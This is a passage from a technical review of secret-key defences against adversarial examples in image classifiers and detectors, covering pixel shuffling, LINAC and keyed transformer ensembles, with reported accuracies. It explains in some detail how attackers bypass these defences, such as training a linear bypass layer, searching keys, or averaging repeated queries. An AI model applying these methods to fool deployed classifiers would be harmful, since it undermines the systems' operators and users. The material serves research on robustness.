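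The difference in clean accuracy is less informative. Hu and colleagues re-implemented the published code, apparently with its original networks, which were much less accurate than ResNet18. The defence's clean accuracy of 81% to 84% therefore doesn't show that the sign changes reduced accuracy.

### Attacks that remain untested

Hu and colleagues tested the scrambled denoiser against only FGSM and PGD, with at most 20 steps. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, from the same year, tested its own keyed defence on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD from ten random starting points, a longer PGD attack aimed at many different wrong labels, and the Square query attack with 10,000 evaluations per run. It also trained a substitute for the secret step. Any of these attacks might have lowered the denoiser's figures.

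The most serious gap in the evaluation is that it includes no query attack. Misleading gradients don't protect against such attacks, which almost completely defeated AprilPyone and Kiya's keyed classifiers. A denoiser might do better because it removes some noise, but Athalye and Carlini showed that a similar denoiser failed to stop damaging perturbations within half the usual budget.

Hu and colleagues discuss an attacker who trains a substitute model on the system's answers. To counter this, they propose training several denoisers with different keys and picking one at random for each image, but leave testing to future work. They argue that an attacker couldn't train denoisers for every possible key, but a few dozen might be enough to find perturbations that work against most of them.

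With public weights, an attacker could also search for the key. The attacker would perturb a known picture, run it through the denoiser under each candidate key and see which key gave the cleanest result. At 1,000 images a second, trying all 47 million keys would take about 13 hours. The search would fail if many wrong keys cleaned the picture equally well, but gradients computed with those keys would probably be good enough for PGD. The second pass that blocked the random-key attack doesn't add any keys, and it may make the right key easier to recognize because it makes the keys behave more differently from each other.

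Anyone who could read the scrambled image inside the device would need far less effort to work out how the pixels were rearranged. Li and Lo (2009), in *Optimal quantitative cryptanalysis of permutation-only multimedia ciphers against plaintext attacks*, show that a cipher that only moves pixels can be broken with a handful of chosen pictures. By their formula, two greyscale pictures are enough at this image size. Hu and colleagues rearrange all three colour channels in the same way, so one colour picture would be enough. If its red values numbered the rows and its green values numbered the columns, the colour of each scrambled pixel would give its original position.

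Hu and colleagues posted their paper in March 2022 and have not revised it since. No independent group appears to have published a test of the design, so the 77.87% is the designers' own measurement, taken against an attacker who had the wrong key and no access to the weights.

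## Attacks that work without the key, and the defences built in reply

In AprilPyone and Kiya's tests, the attacker mostly tried to guess the key or used a wrong one. Rusu and three colleagues at DeepMind used an attack that needs no key in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022). It reduced a pixel-shuffling classifier's robust accuracy to zero.

### Learning a substitute for the secret step

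In AprilPyone and Kiya's threat model, an attacker may have a keyed classifier's weights and training images. The system computes f(t(x)), where t is the secret scrambling step and f is the trained network, so the attacker can run f but not t.

In the standard adaptive attack on a processing step, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker uses a smooth approximation only for the gradient and still runs the real step forwards, which here requires the key. Rusu and colleagues therefore replace the step in both directions with a small trainable layer, h, which they call a parametric bypass approximation:

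1. The attacker puts h in front of the defended network and freezes all the network's weights.
2. The attacker feeds this combination ordinary, unscrambled training images and adjusts the weights of h, written ψ, until the network labels the images correctly.
3. The attacker runs PGD, or any other attack, on the combination and sends the resulting picture to the real system.

The second step solves this problem:

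minimise the average of L(f(h(x; ψ)), y) over the training images, changing only ψ

This is the usual way to train a classifier, except that only h can change. The attacker doesn't need pairs of plain and scrambled images, and sends nothing to the real system until the perturbation is ready.

The method works because f learned to recognize images in one secret arrangement, so its weights depend on the key. If f also classifies the output of h correctly, h is probably producing images in something close to that arrangement. Publishing the weights therefore reveals much of what the key was meant to hide.

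### Why the number of keys doesn't matter

For pixel shuffling, h can be a single linear layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The following weights turn the values 10, 20, 30, 40 into 30, 40, 20, 10:

| Output | Weight on 10 | Weight on 20 | Weight on 30 | Weight on 40 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
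| Fourth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every shuffle can be written as a grid like this, with a single 1 in each row and column. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* also writes its block encryption as a list of values multiplied by a secret matrix.

A colour block of 4 by 4 pixels has 48 values, so its grid has 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights, and the same grid serves every block in the image. An attacker trying keys one by one would have about 10⁶¹ to search, but one using the bypass has to find only the 2,304 weights. Larger blocks add little protection against the bypass. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the number of keys rises to about 10¹⁸⁸⁴, but the grid has only 589,824 weights, far fewer than an ordinary image classifier.

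The weights can also take values between 0 and 1, which makes the search much easier. If a layer takes 60% of an output from the wrong position and 40% from the right one, the network gets a slightly clearer image than if all of it came from the wrong position. The loss falls a little, and its gradient shows how to adjust all 2,304 weights at once. AprilPyone and Kiya's step-by-step search, which only counted correct labels, would have missed most improvements this small. The bypass doesn't have to match the key exactly, as long as the network classifies its output well.

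### Results against block shuffling

Rusu and colleagues trained a large convolutional network, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10 images shuffled in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. It classified 96.98% of clean test images correctly, about five points more than AprilPyone and Kiya's smaller network. They describe shuffling pixel positions, so the three colour values of each pixel may have moved together. That would allow fewer keys than shuffling every colour value separately, but one linear layer can represent either kind of shuffle.

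The bypass layer initially left images unchanged and was trained for 300 passes over the training set. The researchers then ran two forms of PGD, along with Square and AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks that needs no tuning. The table gives the accuracy under all these attacks together, with three transfer attacks for comparison.

| Network used to compute the perturbation | L∞ norm, ε = 8/255 | L2 norm, ε = 0.5 |
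|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 60.65% | 90.41% |
| Network adversarially trained for the L∞ norm | 30.61% | 85.29% |
| Network adversarially trained for the L2 norm | 21.17% | 69.00% |
| Defended network with the bypass | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The L2 norm measures a perturbation by the square root of the sum of its squared changes. If an attacker spreads a budget of 0.5 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each colour value moves by only about 2.3 of its 255 steps. That makes these attacks weaker, and accuracy was still 69% under the best transfer attack. From that result alone, one would conclude that shuffling gives substantial protection in the L2 norm.

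The transfer attacks in the L∞ norm were already damaging, although they used neither the key nor the defended network's weights. AprilPyone and Kiya had run only one transfer test on shuffling, using a substitute network trained on shuffled images, and the attack did little damage. Rusu and colleagues did far more damage with an adversarially trained network that had never seen a shuffled image. Such networks probably rely more on features that other networks also use, so perturbations that fool them transfer more easily.

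### Bit flipping and FFX

The DeepMind paper attacks only shuffling, but bit flipping should be as easy to bypass. Flipping a pixel's bits changes its value from p to 255 − p, which a linear layer can compute by multiplying p by −1 and adding 255. AprilPyone and Kiya's own step-by-step search had already broken bit flipping.

FFX encryption is harder to judge because nobody appears to have published a bypass attack on it. A linear layer can't reproduce FFX's lookup table, but it could learn to pass on the unencrypted half of each block and fill the other positions with a constant. If the network relies mainly on the unencrypted half, perturbations aimed at that half might work. A larger bypass might also learn the table itself, which has only 256 entries. Accuracy under a bypass attack may therefore be far below the 91.48% that AprilPyone and Kiya measured under PGD.

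### LINAC

Rusu and colleagues also designed a keyed defence that a linear layer can't copy. They call it LINAC, for lossy implicit network activation coding. It converts each image in four steps:

1. The key sets the starting weights of a small neural network that takes a pixel's position as input and gives a colour as output.
2. The software trains this small network on the one image until it roughly reproduces the picture. For a CIFAR-10 image, this takes ten passes over the 1,024 pixels.
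3. The software feeds in each pixel's position again and records the 256 values in the network's middle layer.
4. Those values become a new image, with 256 numbers per pixel instead of three, which the classifier receives.

The key is a 64-bit number that seeds a random-number generator and determines the order in which the small network processes the pixels. The network starts from the same weights for every image, so similar pictures should produce similar middle-layer values and the classifier can learn from them. Converting an image takes about as much computing as classifying it, so LINAC roughly doubles the computing needed to run the system.

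The defended classifier's clean accuracy was 93.08%. Rusu and colleagues also tried 100,000 random keys, each on 100 test images. Accuracy averaged about 30%, and the best key reached 57%. Both figures are well above the 10% expected from guessing, so a wrong key still preserves some useful information, though the top score was probably partly luck on such a small sample. The test covered only about one in 180 trillion of the possible keys, but it suggests that good substitutes for the right key are rare, unlike with one pass of the Baker map in Hu and colleagues' defence. An attacker also can't improve a guess gradually, because changing one bit of the seed gives unrelated starting weights.

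The attackers then tried transfer attacks from 23 networks, ten of which were LINAC classifiers with keys the attackers had chosen. Another ten used a simplified LINAC that outputs the small network's copy of the picture instead of its middle layer, which makes BPDA possible.

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Robust accuracy of LINAC, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.91% |
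| Ten LINAC classifiers with other keys | 75.64% |
| Network adversarially trained for the L∞ norm | 54.97% |
| Ten classifiers with simplified LINAC | 51.17% |
| Network adversarially trained for the L2 norm | 39.20% |
| All 23 networks together | 37.04% |
| Defended network with a bypass | 35.32% |

The bypass was a single convolutional layer with about 7,000 weights. With this layer in place of LINAC, the defended network classified 95.35% of clean test images correctly, more than with LINAC itself. PGD reduced this accuracy to 0%, so the network has no robustness of its own. The real system resisted some of the same perturbations only because LINAC responds to them differently from the bypass.

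The 35.32% is an upper limit on LINAC's robust accuracy. An attacker who tried the bypass and all 23 networks on each image would probably lower it further, and so might one with a larger bypass layer. Rusu and colleagues say they do not claim that the classifier is robust. Some of its resistance came from discarding detail. Cutting the passes over the pixels from ten to five raised accuracy under one transfer attack from 44.06% to 49.01%, but lowered clean accuracy from 93.08% to 85.74%.

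### Attacks that need only the system's answers

Rusu and colleagues, like AprilPyone and Kiya in their main paper, assume that the attacker never sees the system's outputs under the correct key. This assumption fails for an online image service, which returns outputs to every customer.

In Square, a query attack, the attacker repeatedly shifts the colours in a random square patch as far as the perturbation budget allows, sends the picture to the system and keeps the change only if the system becomes less confident in the correct label. The attacker doesn't need the key, because the system scrambles every picture with it before classifying. AprilPyone and Kiya needed only 2,000 queries per image to defeat a shuffling classifier this way.

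*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) tests two attacks on an ordinary network and a keyed one, using CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. An automatically tuned form of PGD, which uses gradients, cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 99.03% to 0%, but the keyed network's only from 97.69% to 93.78%. The key gave no protection against Square, which doesn't use gradients and left the ordinary network with 0.85% accuracy and the keyed one with 0.43%.

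A company that runs the classifier on its own server can prevent the bypass attack by hiding the weights, but it still has to answer queries. If the classifier is in a phone or a car, the device's owner may also be able to extract the weights.

### Nine networks and a decoy

AprilPyone and Kiya responded to query attacks with nine networks that vote on the label, each trained with its own key. Users see the class probabilities of one network, the "front-end" model. The researchers tested different block sizes on CIFAR-10 against SPSA, NATTACK and Square, the three query attacks that had defeated a single keyed network, and measured how often the attacks succeeded.

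| Block sizes | Clean accuracy | SPSA | NATTACK | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 in all nine | 95.38% | 58.33% | 9.21% | 11.32% |
| 16 × 16 in all nine | 79.63% | 25.71% | 6.18% | 16.49% |
| 16 × 16 in the front-end model, 2 × 2 in the rest | 95.56% | 8.90% | 1.73% | 0.82% |

The attacker in these tests sees only the front-end model's probabilities, and so learns to fool that model, which has only one of the nine votes. In the best version, the front-end model also uses a different block size from the others, so perturbations that fool it seldom fool them.

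This protection depends on the attacker following the decoy. Some query attacks use only the final label, which all nine networks vote on. These attacks usually need more queries, but they would search for perturbations that change that vote. AprilPyone and Kiya didn't test a label-only attack.

### Keys for pre-trained networks

Training a keyed classifier from scratch on ImageNet takes a lot of computation, because the dataset has 1.28 million training images. In 2023, AprilPyone, by then publishing under the surname MaungMaung, began adapting networks that others had trained on ordinary images.

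These networks suit block scrambling. A vision transformer, for example, cuts an image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and a single linear layer called the patch embedding turns each patch into a list of numbers for the later layers. If the scrambled blocks are the same size as the patches, reordering the patch embedding's weights can undo a shuffle, and the rest of the network then works as before.

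In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) used ConvMixer, a convolutional network that also starts with a patch embedding. They froze every layer except the patch embedding and the final layer, which chooses the label. They then retrained those two layers for one pass on shuffled images, and repeated this for each of five keys. For each new image, the system picks a key at random and uses the two layers trained with it.

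A second paper by the same three researchers, *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023), is about classifiers in phones and cars, each with its own key. An attacker who took one device apart could then fool that device but not the others. The researchers retrained a vision transformer in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 87 million weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes those weights and trains about 1.4 million additional ones, and it took roughly a third as much computing.

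Both papers used AutoAttack on ImageNet with ε = 4/255. They computed perturbations either on the public pre-trained network or on a substitute the attacker retrained with a guessed key.

| Defended network | Clean accuracy | Attack from the public network | Attack from a guessed-key substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer, one key | 71.98% | 64.74% | 70.65% |
| ConvMixer, five keys | 71.55% | 64.74% | 70.05% |
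| Transformer, full fine-tuning, 4 × 4 blocks | 83.40% | 78.76% | 81.45% |
| Transformer, full fine-tuning, 16 × 16 blocks | 82.02% | 78.69% | 79.58% |
| Transformer, LoRA, 4 × 4 blocks | 81.12% | 78.44% | 51.56% |
| Transformer, LoRA, 8 × 8 blocks | 79.94% | 78.69% | 7.62% |
| Transformer, LoRA, 16 × 16 blocks | 79.71% | 78.96% | 0.73% |

Without a key, ConvMixer had a clean accuracy of 80.15% and the transformer 85.10%, and AutoAttack reduced both to zero. With full fine-tuning, the key lowered the transformer's accuracy by less than two points in its best version, and perturbations made with a different key did little harm.

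The LoRA networks failed badly, especially with large blocks. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA doesn't let the patch embedding fully learn the scrambling. A small update can recover only a few patterns from each shuffled patch, and networks with different keys may all recover the same ones. A substitute network with the wrong key would then closely resemble the target. This is a serious problem for the plan to give every device its own key, because the more efficient way of making many networks also lets perturbations transfer between them.

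The ConvMixer paper also lists an older kind of keyed network, ResNet50 with block shuffling. Its accuracy was 75.69% on clean images and 66.95% against perturbations from a public network, but only 10.06% against perturbations from a substitute network that used a guessed key. The transformer paper lists the same network without the guessed-key result.

Choosing among five keys at random did little to protect ConvMixer. When the attacker also trained several keyed versions and averaged their gradients, the attack's success rate rose from 8.46% with one version to 10.93% with three and 14.77% with five. MaungMaung and colleagues tested no more than five, so it isn't clear how far ten or twenty versions would raise the rate. Query attacks on systems with the correct key in place defeated earlier keyed classifiers, but neither paper reports one.

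### Choosing among keyed transformers at random

Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples*, combined four vision transformers with different keys. For each query, the system averages the outputs of either all four or a random three. Submitting the same picture twice can therefore give two different answers, which makes it harder for an attacker using Square to tell whether a change has helped.

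The 2024 paper tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The attack in the tuned PGD column is the same one used in the single-key comparison.

| Defended network | Clean | Tuned PGD | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four keys, all outputs averaged | 98.27% | 98.24% | 1.54% | 1.54% |
| Four keys, random selection | 98.20% | 98.22% | 76.50% | 76.29% |
| Five keys, random selection | 98.23% | 98.18% | 80.08% | 79.85% |

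On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, randomly selecting among four networks gave 79.75% accuracy on clean images and 66.33% under AutoAttack. A plain average gave 7.37% under attack.

Tuned PGD had almost no effect on any of these systems, so the gradients it used were probably useless. Nearly all the difference between the rows comes from the Square attack. Protection depends on the random selection, since using four keys without it gave almost none.

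An attacker could probably remove the randomness by sending each picture, say, 20 times and averaging the answers. If the system picks three of the four networks with equal chances, the average over many repetitions is exactly the average of all four. Square would then be attacking something very close to the plain average in the first row, where it cut accuracy to 1.54%. With four networks there are only five possible selections, so the answers don't vary enough for this to need very many queries. Iijima and colleagues don't report a test with repeated queries.

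The system stays accurate when the attacker knows one key, but not when the attacker knows two. Accuracy under tuned PGD was 98.22% when the attacker knew none of the four keys, 95.65% with one known key, 27.86% with two and 0.26% with all four. A perturbation that fools two of the four networks can often change the averaged prediction.

### Which of these defences faced the bypass attack

None of them did. AprilPyone and Kiya published their voting scheme before the attack existed. Both papers by MaungMaung and colleagues cite Rusu and colleagues, and the ConvMixer paper acknowledges that keyed defences are vulnerable to adaptive attacks. But it assumes the attacker doesn't have the retrained first and last layers, and the bypass attack needs the target's real weights. Based on the network's dimensions, those two layers contain roughly 880,000 numbers for each key, which must stay secret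 along with the key for the defence to work.

The 2024 paper on random ensembles doesn't cite the bypass attack. It says that "unless secret keys are leaked, adversarial attacks do not break key-based defenses", a claim that Rusu and colleagues had disproved for block shuffling two years earlier.

If an attacker obtained the weights, the bypass should be especially easy to build for a vision transformer. The bypass layer and the patch embedding are both linear, so the attacker could merge them and retrain the patch embedding on unencrypted images. For a group of networks, the attacker would retrain each network's patch embedding and run PGD on the average of the networks' outputs. Nobody appears to have published this experiment either.

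### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training remains the main alternative. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks adversarially trained networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack when the attacker knows everything about them. In April 2026, its top network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. That network dates from 2024 and was trained partly on 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. A well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44.04% on the same test.

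| CIFAR-10 defence, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Lowest reported robust accuracy | Withheld from the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network | 93.68% | 73.71% | nothing |
| Block shuffling | 96.98% | 0.00% | the key and the system's answers |
| LINAC | 93.08% | 35.32% | the key and the system's answers |
| Five keyed transformers, random selection | 98.23% | 79.85% | the five keys |

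The keyed transformers appear to beat adversarial training on both measures, and Iijima and colleagues present them as better than the leading defences of the time. But those transformers have not been tested against a bypass attack or repeated queries, and either might greatly reduce their 79.85%. The adversarially trained network scored 73.71% against attackers who had its exact gradients.

The keyed systems would be ineligible for the leaderboard in any case. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, excludes networks that make random choices, as the transformer ensembles do, and networks that run an optimization for each image, as LINAC does. Such features can make standard attacks fail without making the network more robust.

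Even networks that meet the rules can appear more robust than they are. A modified version of the leading network first scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench now ranks it second.

The keyed systems do keep more of their accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in this category were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The five keyed transformers lost only 0.8 points relative to an ordinary one. However, much of their lead over adversarially trained networks comes from the transformer itself, which was pretrained on about 14 million other images and reached 99.03% without any defence.

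## Detectors that depend on a secret key

A detector only has to flag a perturbed image, whereas a keyed classifier has to label it correctly. A secret key may help a detector too, because an attacker who doesn't know what the detector measures can't easily design a perturbation to evade it. Osakabe and colleagues use a key for this purpose, as do Zhu, Dong and colleagues in *Toward Universal Detection of Adversarial Examples via Pseudorandom Classifiers* (2023), Wang, Qi and colleagues in *Towards an Accurate and Secure Detector against Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), and *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network*.

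All four designs receive the image unencrypted and use the key only to hide the test from the attacker. Two of them scramble or encode the image internally before a network processes it, and the other two leave it unchanged.

| Detector | What it examines | What is secret | When it flags an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osakabe and colleagues | the image and a shuffled copy | the order of the values in each block | two classifiers give outputs that don't fit together |
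| *Key-based Network* | the image | a binary code for each class | the network's output matches none of the codes |
| Zhu and colleagues | an encoded copy of the image | the keys for the encoding | any of several networks gives an invalid code |
| Wang and colleagues | the image | which patterns the detector measures | the measurements resemble those of perturbed images |

### Disagreement between two classifiers

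Osakabe and colleagues use two ResNet18 networks, an ordinary classifier and one trained on images whose pixels were shuffled within blocks using a secret key. They expect a perturbation to change the ordinary classifier's prediction but not the keyed classifier's.

For each image, a network produces ten scores called logits, one for each CIFAR-10 class. The detector uses these raw scores, without converting them to probabilities, and joins the two sets into a list of 20 numbers. For a clean picture of a cat, "cat" should score highest in both halves of the list. If the picture has been perturbed, "dog" might score highest in the first half and "cat" in the second.

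The researchers trained the detector on 8,000 clean images and 8,000 attacked versions of them, then tested it on another 2,000 of each. The attacks were FGSM and PGD with ε = 8/255, CW, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a small number of pixels by a large amount. In the table, AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked image as more likely to be attacked than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

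| Attack | Plain classifier's accuracy | Keyed classifier's accuracy | Detector's AUC | Detector's accuracy | Detector's accuracy if trained only on CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 91.6% | – | – | – |
| PGD | 10.0% | 88.2% | 1.000 | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| CW | 10.0% | 91.1% | 0.952 | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| JSMA | 10.4% | 74.3% | 0.952 | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| FGSM | 55.7% | 81.2% | 0.805 | 74.0% | 55.3% |

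The two classifiers' accuracies suggest that the researchers computed the perturbations on the plain classifier alone. This is ideal for the detector because the attack defeats one network and isn't designed to affect the other.

FGSM was the hardest attack to detect. A detector trained on CW images scored 55.3% on it, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Osakabe and colleagues say this is because FGSM is a weak attack, so the two classifiers disagree less often. They add that weak attacks do little harm.

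The table suggests more harm than that. Half the images in each test were clean, so a score of 96.1% on PGD means that the CW-trained detector passed at least 92.2% of the clean images. The FGSM test used the same clean images, so the detector's score of 55.3% there means that it caught at most 18.4% of the FGSM images. The plain classifier mislabelled 44.3% of the FGSM images, so at least about a quarter of the FGSM images were both mislabelled and undetected.

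Lee and colleagues' earlier detector, which uses no key, showed the opposite pattern in the same experiments. When trained and tested on the same attack, it scored 99.0% on FGSM but only 59.8% on CW.

Osakabe and colleagues report no attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector. Such an attacker would try to make the two networks agree on the same wrong label, t:

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) + L(g(s(x + δ)), t) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

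Here f is the plain classifier, g is the keyed one and s is the secret shuffle. An attacker who had both networks' weights could replace s with a trained linear layer, as in the bypass attack. Without the weights, the attacker would have to rely on transfer. That would be harder than fooling the keyed classifier alone, because both networks must give the same wrong answer and perturbations aimed at a particular label transfer less easily.

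### Secret codes for the answers

*Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* describes a digit classifier that outputs a string of bits instead of having one output for each digit. The secret key is a table that gives each digit its own random string, which hides the meaning of the output from anyone without the key. The system flags an image if the output matches none of the ten strings.

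Suppose the code for 3 is 0110100 and the code for 8 is 1011001. An attacker who wants to turn a 3 into an 8 has to change five particular outputs and leave the other two unchanged, without knowing which are which. Only ten of the 128 seven-bit strings are valid, so an output scrambled at random would pass about one time in 13. Longer codes make this much less likely.

The designers tested the idea only on MNIST. The network labelled 98.62% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99.25% for an ordinary one. The detection rate was 99.31% for FGSM at ε = 0.3, a far larger perturbation than researchers use for colour photographs. It was between 94.14% and 95.66% for CW, and 97.83% for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point where the label changes. These rates also count perturbed images that the network labelled correctly without flagging, so they measure robustness and detection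 together.

Codes of more than 40 bits raised the rate above 97% for all three attacks. Accuracy on clean digits fell slightly, from 98.7% to 97.7%, as the codes grew from 5 to 60 bits.

Another experiment added strong random noise to ordinary digits, changing each pixel by up to half the brightness scale. Three ordinary networks gave the same label as the original classifier for 94% to 98% of the noisy digits, but the key-based network did so for only 19%. The designers take this as evidence that perturbations won't transfer to the key-based network. However, it must have raised an alarm or given a different label for the other 81%, so it may reject many noisy images that nobody has attacked.

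The attacker in this threat model knows the original network and how the defence works, but not the codes or the new output layer's weights. The researchers computed every perturbation on the original network, so they never tested an attack on both the classifier and the detector.

The codes also stay secret only as long as those weights do. An attacker with the whole network could run one clean image of each digit through it and read off all ten codes. The attacker could then use PGD to target another digit's code, no matter how many codes the defender had to choose from.

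### Encoded images and several sets of codes

Zhu and colleagues combine secret codes with a keyed change to the image. For CIFAR-10, the system works like this:

1. The software joins the key to each colour value, computes the SHA-256 digest of the result and replaces the value with that digest, which is 32 bytes long.
2. A network reads the encoded image and gives a five-bit answer. Ten of the 32 possible answers contain exactly two 1s, and each stands for one class. The others mean "invalid".
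3. The software rounds outputs above 0.9 to 1 and those below 0.1 to 0. It sets anything in between to 0.5, which can't match a valid code, so an uncertain answer also counts as invalid.
4. Several networks, usually three, do this with different keys and different tables of codes. An invalid answer from any of them flags the image.

If network i catches a perturbed image with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of K networks catches it is:

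1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K)

Three networks that each catch 70% of perturbed images would together catch 97.3% if they failed independently, which is doubtful because perturbations often transfer between networks. False alarms would also increase. If each network wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, three independent ones would flag 14.3%. Zhu and colleagues found that adding networks lowered accuracy on clean images.

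The encoding works as a lookup table that scatters neighbouring colour values, as in AprilPyone and Kiya's FFX method. At first, the scattering made the networks much less accurate than ordinary ones. Varying the training images and adding slight noise to the encoded values narrowed the gap.

The paper also proves a theorem about an attacker who runs PGD on the encoded image and then tries to decode the result. PGD produces new 32-byte strings, but only 256 of the 256³² possible strings correspond to a colour. A random string has a one in 2²⁴⁸ chance of being one of them, so the altered encoding is almost no help in working out how to change the picture. But an attacker with the key can look up the strings for colours within the perturbation budget and use only those.

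#### Attacks on the whole system

Of the four research groups, only Zhu and colleagues attacked the classifier and detector together. In transfer attacks on a set of three networks, the system detected every adversarial example on four of the five datasets. On CIFAR-10, 2.1% of the images perturbed with PGD were misclassified and missed by the detector. When the attacker's substitute networks used the same codes as the defence, that share rose from zero to about 2% on a traffic-sign dataset.

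The researchers also ran CW and PGD on the encoded images, with and without the right keys. They then replaced each altered 32-byte string with the permitted colour value whose table entry was closest to it. On CIFAR-100, 1.95% of CW attacks succeeded with the right keys and 1.91% with random ones. On MNIST, 1.7% of CW attacks succeeded with the right keys, and PGD never did.

It is suspicious that the right keys helped attackers so little, because every attack worked in AprilPyone and Kiya's tests when the attacker had the correct key. On MNIST, PGD changed about 90% of the encoded bytes and nearly always changed the network's classification, but converting the result back to colours gave almost the original picture.

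The arithmetic of the conversion explains this. Let φ(a) be the table entry for colour a, let x now stand for the original colour value, and let g be the change that PGD made to its entry. The attack chooses the colour a with the smallest value of:

‖φ(a) − φ(x) − g‖² = ‖φ(a) − φ(x)‖² − 2g·(φ(a) − φ(x)) + ‖g‖²

The first term on the right is zero for the original colour and large for every other colour, because unrelated digests are far apart. Unless g is very large, the original colour gives the lowest value, so the pixel doesn't change.

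Zhu and colleagues noticed that the conversion was undoing the attack and tried two alternatives. One forced every altered string to become a different colour, which changed almost all the values at once, whether or not each change helped the attack. PGD did only slightly better with this version. The other converted the encoding back to colours after every step, but each conversion still tended to keep the existing colour. Compared with the first attack, it did no better with PGD and worse with CW.

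They also tried the standard method of replacing the encoding with a smooth approximation, using polynomials that passed through all 256 table entries. The gradients ranged from 10⁻²⁰⁰ to 10²⁰⁰, too wide a range for PGD. They conclude that this type of attack doesn't apply to their defence. The failure may be due more to the polynomials, which swing wildly when forced through so many scattered points, than to the defence.

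An attacker with the key and weights could avoid the problem by comparing the permitted colours directly. The attacker could use the gradient to estimate how much each replacement would help at each pixel, change only the few most useful pixels, and then recompute the gradient. Zhu and colleagues don't report such an attack, so the low success rates of attacks using the right keys are weak evidence that the system is secure once the keys leak.

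Their query attack, HopSkipJump, is more informative because it needs only the system's final answers, not gradients. The researchers allowed it 10,000 queries per image. On most datasets, the typical change it needed to make to an image was larger than for the other detectors they tested. The defence therefore made the attack harder, but the typical size of the change doesn't show how often the attack would succeed within the usual size limit.

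### Secret measurements of the image

Wang and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and put a separate detector in front of it. The detector relies on the fact that a perturbation adds fine detail almost everywhere, including in a clear sky, while most fine detail in a photograph is at edges and in textures such as grass.

The detector measures this detail by comparing the image with many wave-like patterns, which it builds from a family of functions called Krawtchouk polynomials. For each pattern, it computes:

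c = sum over all pixels of K(i; n, P₁) × K(j; m, P₂) × v(i, j)

Here v(i, j) is the value of the pixel in column i and row j. The numbers n and m set how many ripples the pattern has across and down the picture, and P₁ and P₂ shift the ripples. The key seeds a random-number generator that produces all four numbers, so a different key gives a different detector. The software adds up the results for patterns of similar fineness and passes the totals to a support vector machine, a simple classifier trained on clean and attacked images.

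Adding a perturbation δ to the image changes each measurement by c(δ), because c(x + δ) = c(x) + c(δ). An attacker who knew the patterns could therefore search for a perturbation that fools the classifier but keeps c(δ) close to zero for every pattern. The secret key is meant to prevent this.

The detector did well on MNIST against attacks absent from its training data. When trained on PGD alone, it was 99.93% accurate on FGSM, 90.07% on FAB (an attack that looks for very small changes) and 89.28% on Square. In a harder test, the researchers trained one detector on 15 attacks, with only 333 examples of each. Accuracy was close to 100% for most of them and lowest for DeepFool, at about 87%.

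Many of the tests on photographs used universal perturbations, in which an attacker adds the same pattern to every image. A shared pattern is probably easier to recognize than a separate perturbation for each image. On several face datasets, the detector caught nearly all of the universal perturbations.

Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who knows everything about the detector except the key, but they test only attackers who ignore the detector. They rely on earlier work on choosing features at random to address the stronger attacker. They argue that this attacker couldn't tell which patterns to avoid, and that avoiding too many would make it harder to fool the classifier.

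The attacker could test that argument by training, say, 20 detectors with different keys and looking for a perturbation that evades them all. If detectors work about equally well with any key, they probably respond to similar traces, so a perturbation that evades all 20 might well evade the real detector.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detectors have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten detectors and found that many missed perturbations even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. They concluded that adversarial examples need not have the properties researchers had used to recognize them. None of the ten detectors had a secret key, so the result doesn't settle how well detectors with a key work.

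*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to doubt such detectors. A detector that is reliable up to a perturbation budget of ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, though the classifier may be far too slow to use.

Suppose a detector is reliable up to 8/255. In other words, it accepts the clean image x and labels it correctly, and for every image within 8 steps of x, it either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. An attacker now changes x by up to 4 steps. The new classifier labels the result as follows:

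1. It runs the detector on the attacked image. If there is no alarm, it uses the detector's label.
2. If there is an alarm, it searches all images within 4 steps of the attacked one until it finds one that the detector accepts. It uses the label of that image.

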